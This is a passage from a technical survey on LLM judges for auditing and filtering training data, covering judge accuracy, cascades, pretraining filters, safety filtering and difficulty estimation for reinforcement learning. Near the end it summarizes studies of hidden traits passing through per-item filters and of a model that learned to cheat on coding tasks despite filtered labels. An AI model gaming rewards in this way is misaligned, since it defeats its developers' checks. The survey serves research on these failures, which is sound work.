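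Kappa helps identify judges that look accurate only because flaws are rare. If 5% of items are flawed, a judge that passes everything is right 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Kappa does not distinguish false alarms from misses, and it depends on how common flaws are in the sample. Deciding what to do with flagged items also requires precision and recall.

### When flaws are rare

Suppose a judge is right on 90% of sound items and 90% of flawed ones. The table shows its results on two datasets of 10,000 items.

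| | 5% flawed | 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items flagged | 450 of 500 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Sound items flagged | 950 of 9,500 | 500 of 5,000 |
| Precision | 32% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but two thirds of its flags are wrong in the first. A test on a balanced sample would therefore overstate its precision on a dataset with few flaws.

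If the pipeline deletes every flagged item in the first dataset, it loses 950 sound items to remove 450 flawed ones. Only 50 of the remaining 8,600 items, or 0.6%, are flawed, which may justify the loss when data are plentiful and cheap. It doesn't justify the loss for reinforcement learning tasks, for which Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted $200 to $2,000 each, because the 950 sound tasks would have cost at least $190,000. For those tasks, it makes more sense to send flagged items to a reviewer, who reads 1,400 items instead of 10,000, finds a flaw in about one of every three, and can repair the flawed items instead of losing them.

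Automatic deletion can also change what kind of items remain. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) used judges to check pairs of sentences in which one was supposed to be more acceptable than the other. They counted a pair as flawed if no more than half of the human raters chose the intended sentence, though some of those pairs may reflect differences of dialect. The main judge flagged 426 of the 1,693 Quebec French pairs, but only 85 of those were flawed, and it missed another 27 flawed pairs.

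The sound pairs that the judge wrongly flagged were harder for language models than the sound pairs it passed. Across the French pairs and a smaller English set, ten models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on them. Deleting every pair the judge flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random left it unchanged. Tang and Qu studied benchmarks and did not train on the filtered data. But if a judge makes similar mistakes on training data, deleting what it flags would remove some of the hard, sound items that a policy could learn most from.

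### Sampling the items the judge passed

Reviewing only the items a judge flags reveals its false alarms but not the flawed items it missed. Tang and Qu's English set had 348 sentence pairs, 19 of them flawed. Judges that had to choose the better sentence agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught 9–20% of the flawed pairs, while a single person caught 47%.

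Even with many judges, a sample of what they pass still needs to be checked. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked a set of labels, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid ones.

A clean sample sets an upper limit on the error rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If a share p of the items is flawed, the chance that n random items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

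p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The limit is about 3% for 100 clean items and about 1% for 300. In the example above, 3% of the 8,600 unflagged items would be about 250 misses, so a clean sample of 100 would be consistent with a recall as low as 64%, even though the judge's true recall is 90%. A clean sample would also be common, because the 8,600 items contain only 50 misses and a sample of 100 would include none of them 56% of the time.

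If the sample of 100 unflagged items does contain one miss, the whole group contains an estimated 86. Zhang and colleagues found two faulty tasks among 79 that their audit had cleared, which is consistent with an error rate as high as nearly 8%.

### Revising the prompt and testing again

False alarms and misses often come from a few shared causes, such as an exception that the criterion omits, and the labelled sample shows what to change in the prompt. Once someone has used the sample to revise the prompt, it is no longer a fair test of the judge. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments, such as rewording a sentence after looking over the disagreements, as fitting the judge to those items.

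*BiasTrace* (2026), which used a judge to label behaviours in models' reasoning, chose the judge and prompt on 21 labelled items and ran the final test on 86 others. It also dropped two labels on which the judge's kappa stayed below 0.3.

Even a small revision to the judge calls for a new test. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models which of two responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority verdict on the same pair, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. The responses were deliberately close in quality and both judges are now old, so the rates would probably be lower for clear-cut flaws. Running the judge twice on the same sample takes little compute and shows how often its verdicts change.

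The test should cover the verdict the pipeline acts on. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) validated only the final labels of its judging pipeline, because a series of mostly correct decisions can combine into a wrong one. For example, if a pipeline flags any item that fails one of five criteria, and each check independently raises a false alarm on 2% of sound items, the pipeline will flag 9.6% of them.

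### How to put the question

A pointwise judge assesses one item at a time, while a pairwise judge chooses between two. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of responses and rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored each response separately. When two responses followed the instructions equally well, four judges declared a tie in only 2–7% of pairwise comparisons, but gave both the same score 85–93% of the time when scoring them separately.

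Pairwise questions have advantages too. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that pairwise judgements agree better with human ones, and that responses written to deceive a judge fool pointwise scoring more easily than pairwise comparison. In Tang and Qu's English set, rating each sentence separately raised the share of flawed pairs caught from 9–20% to 38–52% but also caused more false alarms.

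A pointwise question makes sense for finding flaws, since whether an answer key is wrong doesn't depend on other answer keys. Pairwise questions suit relative properties such as difficulty. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends asking each pairwise question with the items in both orders, and treating the pair as a tie or sending it to a person if the judge's choice changes with the order.

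Whether to show the judge a reference answer depends on what it is checking. If the judge is assessing responses and the reference is trustworthy, the judge doesn't need to solve the problem itself. Without a reference, judges tend to work out their own answer and compare the response with it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a mistake in the judge's own working in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct response to a hard problem.

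Showing a judge the reference it is auditing can bias its verdict. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges decided whether two records described the same thing. Prompts that showed the existing label failed, while one that hid it brought out the judges' ability to tell matches from non-matches. Tang and Qu also showed judges the intended label. The judges caught more flawed pairs than with forced choice but raised more false alarms, and none had a higher F1 than a single person. It is safer to get the judge's answer first and then compare it with the reference.

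The same concern applies to pass rates, which Zhang and colleagues withheld from their judges. The evidence about labels supports that choice but does not test it directly.

Asking the judge about one criterion per call is also more a matter of good practice than of measured benefit. It lets a lab count errors separately for each criterion and correct one prompt without affecting the others, but it requires more calls.

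### Why extra judges add less than expected

Audits such as the one of SWE-Gym use judges from two model families, in the hope that one will catch the other's mistakes. This works only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine frontier models from seven families on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured how closely the judges' errors coincided and applied a formula from survey sampling:

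effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. φ is 1 if the judges err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel had 9/4.13 = 2.18 effective votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Judges from different families were barely more independent than judges from the same family. The average correlation was 0.389 between families and about 0.436 within them. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Many of the items were ambiguous, which might explain some of the overlap, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. All of Kohli's tasks asked for a classification or a preference, so the number of effective votes may differ for code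 audits.

The overlap greatly reduces the precision gained by requiring two judges to agree. For example, two judges might each be right 90% of the time on a dataset with 5% flawed items. Flagging only the items that both flag would raise precision from 32% to 81% if their errors were independent, but only to about 50% if their errors had a correlation of 0.39 among both sound and flawed items.

The panel also scored about the same as its best member on one dataset (72.0%, compared with 71.8% for Qwen3-32B) and worse than its best member on a second (77.7%, compared with 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5). A laboratory can't know which judge is best without labelled items, so money for extra judges may be better spent on labels. A second check is also more useful when its errors have a different source from the first's, as they do when it runs the code.

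### Why stronger models are harder to judge

A judge that does well on one model's responses may do badly on another's. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without reference answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

They attribute the fall to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weaker models contradict themselves or make visible slips, while stronger ones may overlook a case early on and reason consistently from there. At these rates, if half of the solutions are wrong and the judge accepts every correct one, 24% of the Llama solutions it accepts are wrong, compared with 45% of the Qwen solutions.

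Verifiers make the opposite error, rejecting correct responses, more often on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the verifiers in this study rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

A stronger judge may not solve the problem. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the models being judged improved. All of these models are now old, so the exact rates won't apply to current ones. Zhou and colleagues did not follow a policy through training. But since a policy is meant to improve, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of a run.

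### Ordering checks from cheap to expensive

Few laboratories can afford to have an expert read every item. A cascade runs the cheapest check first and passes only suspicious items to the next check. A typical order is fixed rules, a small judge, a strong judge, execution (running the code or recomputing the answer) and a person.

Suppose rules remove the malformed items at almost no cost, leaving 100,000 items, of which 5,000 are flawed. Each automatic stage catches 90% of the flawed items that reach it. The small judge also wrongly flags 20% of sound items, and the next two stages each wrongly flag 10%. The prices in the table are invented but reasonable.

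| Stage | Items checked | Price each | Cost | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge | 100,000 | $0.001 | $100 | 4,500 | 19,000 |
| Strong judge | 23,500 | $0.05 | $1,175 | 4,050 | 1,900 |
| Execution | 5,950 | $0.50 | $2,975 | 3,645 | 190 |
| Person | 3,835 | $20 | $76,700 | | |

The total cost is $80,950, compared with $2 million for a person to read everything. The cascade finds 73% of the flaws, and the other 1,355 stay in the dataset because an item that any stage clears is never checked again. The early stages should therefore be set to miss as few flaws as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. For another $6,000, a person could read 300 of the cleared items to estimate how many flaws remain.

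Human review accounts for nearly all the cost, so the price of the judges has little effect on the total. Without the small judge, the strong judge would read all 100,000 items. The total would rise to $112,000, but the cascade would find 405 more flaws, at an added cost of about $77 each. That is worth paying if a flawed task wastes hundreds of dollars of computing.

The calculation assumes that the stages err independently. If the two judges' errors were as correlated as those Kohli measured, the strong judge would wrongly flag about 6,300 sound items instead of 1,900. Execution would clear most of these if its errors were unrelated to the judges' errors.

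A cascade can also run in the other direction. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that used a small model to recheck only the answers that a strict rule-based checker had rejected. The system improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the judge, prompt and kind of data tested. Manoharan and colleagues recalibrate every quarter and whenever the judge model changes, a rule of thumb rather than an experimental finding. A provider may update a model without changing its name, so recording the exact version, prompt and settings with every result is useful. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of labelled items will show whether its verdicts have changed, but a laboratory that keeps adjusting the prompt to suit those items will need new ones.

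A judge that reads a policy's responses needs a new test for each new policy and for a much later checkpoint of the same policy. A judge that audits stored answer keys doesn't need a new test just because the policy has changed.

A new data source can change both the share of flawed items and the judge's error rates. Arawjo gives an example with 860 student essays on four topics. The average score from six judges agreed well with trained raters, with a kappa of 0.66 (weighted so that larger disagreements count for more). But the judges' scores differed highly significantly between topics, while the human scores showed no significant difference. The judges had mainly scored essays on one topic too high. A laboratory that used such scores to choose between data sources could pick one because its judge overrates it, so it should label a random sample from each source and correct for the judge's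 average error on that source before comparing them.

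## Filtering pretraining and fine-tuning data

Using a strong judge to process all of a model's pretraining data would take too much compute to be practical. Processing a token takes a language model about a third as much compute as training on it. If a judge with 70 billion parameters processed all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of English web pages, it would use about as much compute as training a model of the same size on 5 trillion tokens. This would take about 1.5 million GPU hours on H100 GPUs, each running at 400 trillion operations a second.

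The usual solution is to have the judge score a small sample and train a much cheaper model to imitate it:

1. Write a rubric, check the judge against human labels, and have it score a random sample of pages.
2. Train a small classifier to predict the judge's scores.
3. Run the classifier over the whole collection.
4. Choose a threshold and discard the pages below it.
5. Train models on the filtered and unfiltered text and compare them.

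### FineWeb-Edu

The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues made by filtering FineWeb for educational value (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The judge built up each score one criterion at a time, which worked better than a single overall rating. Judges tend to favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts, so the researchers prompted this one to focus on school-level knowledge.

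The classifier used an existing embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers representing its content, and a linear regression to predict a score from those numbers. Penedo and colleagues trained only the regression, on 410,000 of the scored pages, and kept the other 50,000 for testing. At a threshold of 3, the classifier's F1 on the test pages was 0.82. This was calculated against Llama's scores, so it measures how well the classifier reproduces the judge's scores, including the judge's systematic mistakes. Scoring all of FineWeb with the classifier took 6,000 H100 hours, about 1/240 of the estimate for scoring it with the judge.

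Keeping pages that scored 3 or more left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the collection. The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each version, filtered and unfiltered. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

### Choosing the threshold

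A lower threshold keeps far more text. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a version of FineWeb-Edu with a threshold of 2 has 5.4 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues preferred a threshold of 3 because it best balanced performance on knowledge and reasoning tests with performance on other benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

The best threshold also depends on how long training will last. A run of 350 billion tokens uses only part of FineWeb-Edu, but a run of 15 trillion would have to repeat it more than eleven times. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) object for this reason to filters that remove 90% of a crawl. They combined several classifiers, relied less on fixed rules, and had a model rephrase text to make more usable data.

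### Testing a filter by training on its output

One way to test a filter is to train a model from scratch on the data it selects. *MiniCPM4* (MiniCPM Team, 2025) reports that this takes about 1,200 GPU hours for a model with one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and a laboratory may want to test dozens of filters. The team reduced this to about 110 GPU hours per test by taking a model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and training it on another 10 billion, with the candidate data making up 30% of the mixture. This shorter test measures the data's effect at the end of training, which may differ from its effect over a whole run.

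The team used this test to choose training examples for their classifier. They replaced the embedding model with fastText, a much simpler classifier that works from words and short phrases. It can score 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 CPUs and no GPU. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and their own selection, UltraFineWeb, using about 100 billion tokens for each model. The table gives accuracy in percent on seven of the nine English benchmarks, with the average over all nine.

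| Benchmark | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | UltraFineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.8 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 59.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25.2 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 34.3 | 31.5 | 36.5 |
| HellaSwag | 42.9 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 39.0 | 38.1 | 39.6 |
| Average of nine | 42.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |

FineWeb-Edu scored higher than plain FineWeb on average but beat it on only four of the nine benchmarks. Its large gains were on exam and science questions, as expected from a rubric about school-level knowledge, and most of its losses were on everyday common sense. A lab that tested the filter only on ARC would overrate it, so the benchmarks in step 5 should include abilities that the rubric does not mention.

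### Filtering in many languages

*FineWeb-Edu* used an English judge on English text. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (JQL; Ali, Brack et al., 2025) extended the method to 35 European languages. Fifteen annotators first scored 511 English documents for educational value, with three scores per document. In a pilot before the annotators were trained, some of them misunderstood the task despite written guidelines. After training, a majority agreed on the score for 78.5% of the documents. The researchers then machine-translated the documents and tested candidate judges on every language.

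Each judge was evaluated by rank correlation, which measures how closely its ordering of the documents matches the human ordering, because filtering depends more on the order than on the exact scores. Gemma-3-27B ranked documents best but did relatively poorly at matching the exact human scores, so a test based on exact scores might have rejected it.

Gemma and two other judges, from the Mistral and Llama families, then scored up to 500,000 documents in each language. For each judge, the researchers trained a small network to predict its scores from the embeddings of one shared multilingual model. On average, the networks ranked documents slightly better than the judges they imitated, though they did worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque.

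The three networks ranked the documents similarly, with correlations above 0.87, but their scores differed. The network trained on Gemma's scores gave the highest scores, and the one trained on Llama's gave the lowest. A fixed threshold of 3 would therefore keep different amounts of text depending on the network. Ali and colleagues used percentiles instead and kept a document only if all three networks placed it above the same percentile.

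The JQL paper compared its judge-based filter with the fixed rules of FineWeb2, FineWeb's multilingual successor, by training 2-billion-parameter models in 13 languages. With the cut at the 60th percentile, JQL kept 4.8% more text than the rules, and the final benchmark score was 4.6% higher in relative terms. With the cut at the 70th percentile, it kept 15.8% less text and the score was 7.2% higher. The first result shows that a judge-based filter can improve the data while keeping more text. However, the human labels covered only English originals, so the test could not show whether the judges recognise good writing that originated in the other languages.

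A filter can work on a language that its classifier never saw in training. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate curated material, such as exam questions and encyclopaedia text, from random web pages, without a judge scoring the pages. They trained models with one billion parameters on 103 billion tokens of filtered text. In Spanish, average accuracy was 36.4% without filtering, 37.5% with a Spanish classifier and 38.6% with one trained on many languages. In Chinese, the figures were 40.2%, 41.9% and 42.4%.

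A classifier trained only on Nordic languages selected better French data than one trained on French. Turki and colleagues can't tell whether it learned something general about quality or only the formatting that the curated sources share across languages. If it learned the formatting, the filter could reject good text that is formatted differently.

### Removing lines and rewriting text

A filter that works on whole pages leaves the menus and copyright notices in the pages it keeps. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) filtered individual lines instead. GPT-4o mini read 20,000 FineWeb documents, up to 15 lines at a time, and either marked each line as clean or wrote a label for what was wrong with it. It produced 547 labels. The researchers discarded those that were rare or mostly described good lines, and grouped the rest into eight categories, such as spam, navigation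 menus and legal notices. About 14% of lines fell into one of these categories.

Two people checked 726 lines, and their average kappa with the model was 0.70. They could see the model's labels, which probably raised the agreement.

A small classifier trained on the labels then scored every line in a 10-billion-token sample. Removing lines that scored below 0.5 cut the data by 8%, and removing those below 0.9 cut it by 25%. Henriksson and colleagues trained five 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on the unfiltered data and five on each filtered version. On HellaSwag, the models trained on filtered data reached the unfiltered models' best score about 6,000 steps sooner in a run of about 19,000, and finished slightly higher. They used no other benchmark and did not compare their filter with removing the same amount of text at random. HellaSwag consists of ordinary prose, so it would not reveal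 any harm from removing references, code or contact details.

For program code, rewriting has helped much more than filtering. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B for 50 billion tokens, 16% of them Python code, and varied only how they prepared the code. They tested the resulting models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and on a version of it with more test cases.

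They first removed files that would not compile, then those that scored badly with a linter, a program that checks code against fixed style rules. Filtering with the linter added more than one point. Then they had Llama-3.3-70B score each file from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, such as readability, and dropped files that scored below 6. This added less than one further point.

When Fujii and colleagues had the same model rewrite the files for style, the gain was 7 to 9 points. A second rewrite, which made each file self-contained and its algorithms more efficient, added another 5 to 6. Rewriting took only 1.22 times as much compute as scoring, so they dropped the judge from their pipeline. Rewriting mathematical web pages added 12.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 7.6 on the harder MATH.

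Part of the gain may come from learning a stronger model's way of writing code, which scoring cannot provide. Rewriting also passed on unwanted habits. After the style rewrite, scores on another benchmark, MBPP, fell by about 10 points because the models chose function names that did not match those in its tests. Fujii and colleagues excluded MBPP because they thought the mismatch hid the models' real ability, but a user whose code depends on particular names would have the same problem.

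### What quality classifiers select

Many filters use a classifier instead of judge scores. They train it to tell a small trusted collection from the crawl, then keep the pages with the highest predicted probability of belonging to the trusted collection. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) argues against the usual explanation for why this helps, which is that the kept pages resemble the trusted ones.

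An ideal classifier of this type gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_crawl(x))

where the two terms are how common such a page is in the trusted collection and in the crawl. Suppose one type of page makes up 10% of both. Its score is 0.5. Another type makes up 2% of the trusted collection but only 0.1% of the crawl, so its score is 0.02/0.021, or 0.95. The filter strongly prefers the second type, even though the first is five times as common in the trusted collection. It rewards a page for being unlike the crawl as well as for being like the trusted text.

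Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on ever smaller selections from a large crawl. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter. But for most trusted collections, the models got better at predicting the trusted text at first, then worse. For two of the collections, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. The kept pages had become less like the trusted collection as a whole and more like the part of it that least resembled the crawl.

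They then tested whether a laboratory with unlimited trusted text should train directly on it. They built a large "high-quality" set by taking the top 20% of the crawl, using OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and responses, as the trusted text. They then used this set as the trusted text for a second filter and trained a model on the top 1% of what that filter selected. Its accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the high-quality set. The second filter was also much stricter than the first, so the result doesn't show that filtered web text would beat a carefully written collection of the same size.

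Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether a score measures quality in general. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner one should predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text. This mostly held when they created the dirty text by shuffling the words of some documents. It did not hold for the classifier's selections, which suggests that the score reflects style or subject more than quality.

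They conclude that such filters are mainly useful for removing bad text, and that laboratories should not use them to select a tiny "golden" subset. This advice seems to conflict with their own finding that the strictest filters often did best on ARC-Easy, but the two are compatible if strict filters mainly make the data more like the benchmark. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learns from a judge's scores, so the formula does not apply to it directly, but its uneven results across benchmarks fit the same pattern.

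### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a judge to rate every example, so no classifier is needed. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li et al., 2023) used ChatGPT to rate 52,000 instruction-response pairs and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5 out of 5. A model trained on these pairs did better than one trained on the full set when GPT-4 compared their answers.

*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao et al., 2024) tested a much simpler rule, which keeps the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. Model judges preferred the model trained on these examples to models trained on the AlpaGasus selection. Judges often favour long answers, so the comparison may overstate the rule's benefit. The result still shows that a judge-based filter needs to beat simple rules like this one as well as the unfiltered data.

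Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments for *OpenThoughts*, a collection of questions with step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model. They tried many ways of checking the solutions and discarding doubtful ones, but none gave a significant improvement over training on all of them. Choosing better questions did help, including selecting them by difficulty. Discarding doubtful solutions may not have helped because a solution with a wrong final answer can still demonstrate useful steps, or because checking answers tends to remove the hardest questions, on which the stronger model makes the most mistakes.

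This result concerns imitation of long solutions and may not carry over to short factual answers, where a model can learn little from a wrong response except the error. It is safest to test the filter directly, especially one as strict as the filter in *CM2*, which rejected nearly nine in ten dialogues. The test is to train one model on the kept examples, one on an equal number chosen at random, and one on the full set, each for the same number of steps. If the random subset works as well as the filtered one, the judge's selection has not helped.

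### Removing dangerous knowledge

A laboratory can also filter pretraining data for safety, so that the model never learns how to make a weapon. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. A keyword list flagged documents that might concern biological weapons, and a small classifier then selected which of them to remove. The resulting models showed much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

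The main advantage of filtering was that the missing knowledge was hard to restore. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, and safeguards added after pretraining tend to break quickly. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier methods withstood. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection if the model can search for the missing documents.

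Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). It used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The trained model's above-chance accuracy on questions about such weapons fell by about a third, with little effect on harmless abilities.

Safety filters need a different threshold from quality filters. A quality filter that misses some bad pages does little harm, because good pages dilute them. But if a crawl contains 100,000 documents about a dangerous technique and a safety filter catches 95% of them, the model can still learn from the other 5,000. A safety filter should therefore be tuned for very high recall, even though this produces more false alarms. Those false alarms remove harmless text on neighbouring subjects, so the tests after training should cover ordinary biology and chemistry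 as well as general benchmarks.

### What filtering removes by accident

Filters can also remove whole subjects and ways of writing. Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 samples from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu. The filtered set had a larger share of text about education, history and politics, and a smaller share about business, law, entertainment and travel.

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted text from Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than models trained on FineWeb. The FineWeb models did better on Reddit, 4chan and a set of Twitter posts in African American English. The rubric for educational value had no rule against that dialect, but it seems to have made it rarer in the training data, since few people write lessons in it. Scores on MMLU or ARC would not show this loss.

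The judge's biases can have the same effect. In the line-level study, Henriksson and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o mini sometimes labelled mild expressions such as "shut up" as toxic, and they corrected some of these labels by hand. A classifier trained on the uncorrected labels would have applied the same overly strict standard to millions of documents.

A laboratory can find such losses before training by breaking down the removed text by subject, dialect and source. If the filter removes much more from some groups than from others, the laboratory can set a separate percentile threshold for each group, so that the filter keeps the highest-scoring pages from each.

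### Traits that no single example shows

Every filter described so far examines one item at a time. Some traits can pass through such a filter because they exist only in the pattern across many examples. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it:

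1. They tell a teacher model that it loves an animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

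A judge reading any one of these lists would find nothing wrong with it, and the filter in step 2 is about as strict as possible.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of added ones, with the number set by the rank. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The Qwen student named wolves 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on data from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one. Pretraining normally updates all the weights, so if these results hold more widely, the risk is greater in LoRA fine-tuning than in pretraining.

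The effect also occurs with ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a preference for an animal paraphrased sentences, and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to score the paraphrases for faithfulness to the original and discard the unfaithful ones. Preferences for dolphins and eagles still reached the student, even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers transferred to Llama-3.1-8B in a similar way, despite a stricter filter. Nief and colleagues had found no effect in Llama 3.1 with numbers, so the type of data appears to matter too.

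The judge can be the source of the trait, as in the experiment where owl-loving models chose between near-identical photographs. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that biased judges can shift a student just by choosing the better of two responses. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, observed small shifts in 17 of 48 settings where a judge's scores were the reward, and detected none when the judge and student came from different model families. Using a judge from another family is therefore a sensible precaution, although the evidence comes from small models and mostly concerns harmless preferences.

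*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) studied a behaviour that laboratories worry about, cheating on coding tasks. The researchers prompted a model to cheat, removed every response that did, and trained the model on the honest ones without the prompt. The trained model cheated more often than before. A judge that checked only the final code would have passed every training example, but the responses contained more reasoning about cheating than usual, and the researchers think the model learned from that reasoning.

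Reading the reasoning as well as the answer would help in this case, but not with the lists of numbers. For those, a lab needs to know which model wrote each example and what prompt it had, and to test the trained model for traits that the model that wrote the examples might have passed on.

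## Estimating how hard a question is

A policy learns nothing from a question it always solves or never solves, even if the question is clear and its answer key is correct. Laboratories estimate difficulty mainly by having a model attempt the question several times and counting how often it passes, or by having a judge read the question and rate it. Counting passes is more reliable but uses much more compute, so some pipelines combine the two methods.

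### Why training favours the middle range

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. *HTPO* (2026) therefore defines difficulty as the share of the current policy's attempts that fail, which changes as the policy learns. The developers of Skywork-OR1, a family of open reasoning models, had two starting models attempt each of about 105,000 mathematics problems 16 times. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 32.4% of the problems every time, and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 42.0%. The smaller model solved another 46.2% only some of the time, compared with 37.3% for the larger one, so each needed its own training set.

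If the reward is 1 or 0 and the pass rate is p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). It is highest at a pass rate of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. A group of rollouts carries gradient unless all of them pass or all of them fail. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of identical rewards in a group of G as p^G + (1 − p)^G, so for a group of eight:

P(carries gradient) = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

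| Pass rate | Reward variance | Group of 8 carries gradient | Group of 16 carries gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 8% | 15% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 34% | 56% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 57% | 81% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | more than 99% |

At a pass rate of 5%, about two thirds of the groups of eight produce no gradient because every rollout fails. Groups with a lopsided mix of passes and failures also produce smaller updates than balanced ones. The average absolute advantage in a group of eight is 1 when four rollouts pass but only 0.66 when one passes.

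*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case by training on 190 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates, so training mainly held the policy close to its starting point.

### What filtering by pass rate gains

The most direct test of filtering during training comes from Bae, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They begin with a theoretical argument for the middle range. For each question, they compare the starting policy with the best policy that training could reach under a KL penalty of weight β. The distance D between the two, measured as a KL divergence, represents how much the policy can still learn from the question. They derive this bound:

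D ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The right-hand side is largest at a pass rate of 50% and zero at both extremes. However, it is an approximation and not a true lower bound. Bae and colleagues also give the exact distance:

D = ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

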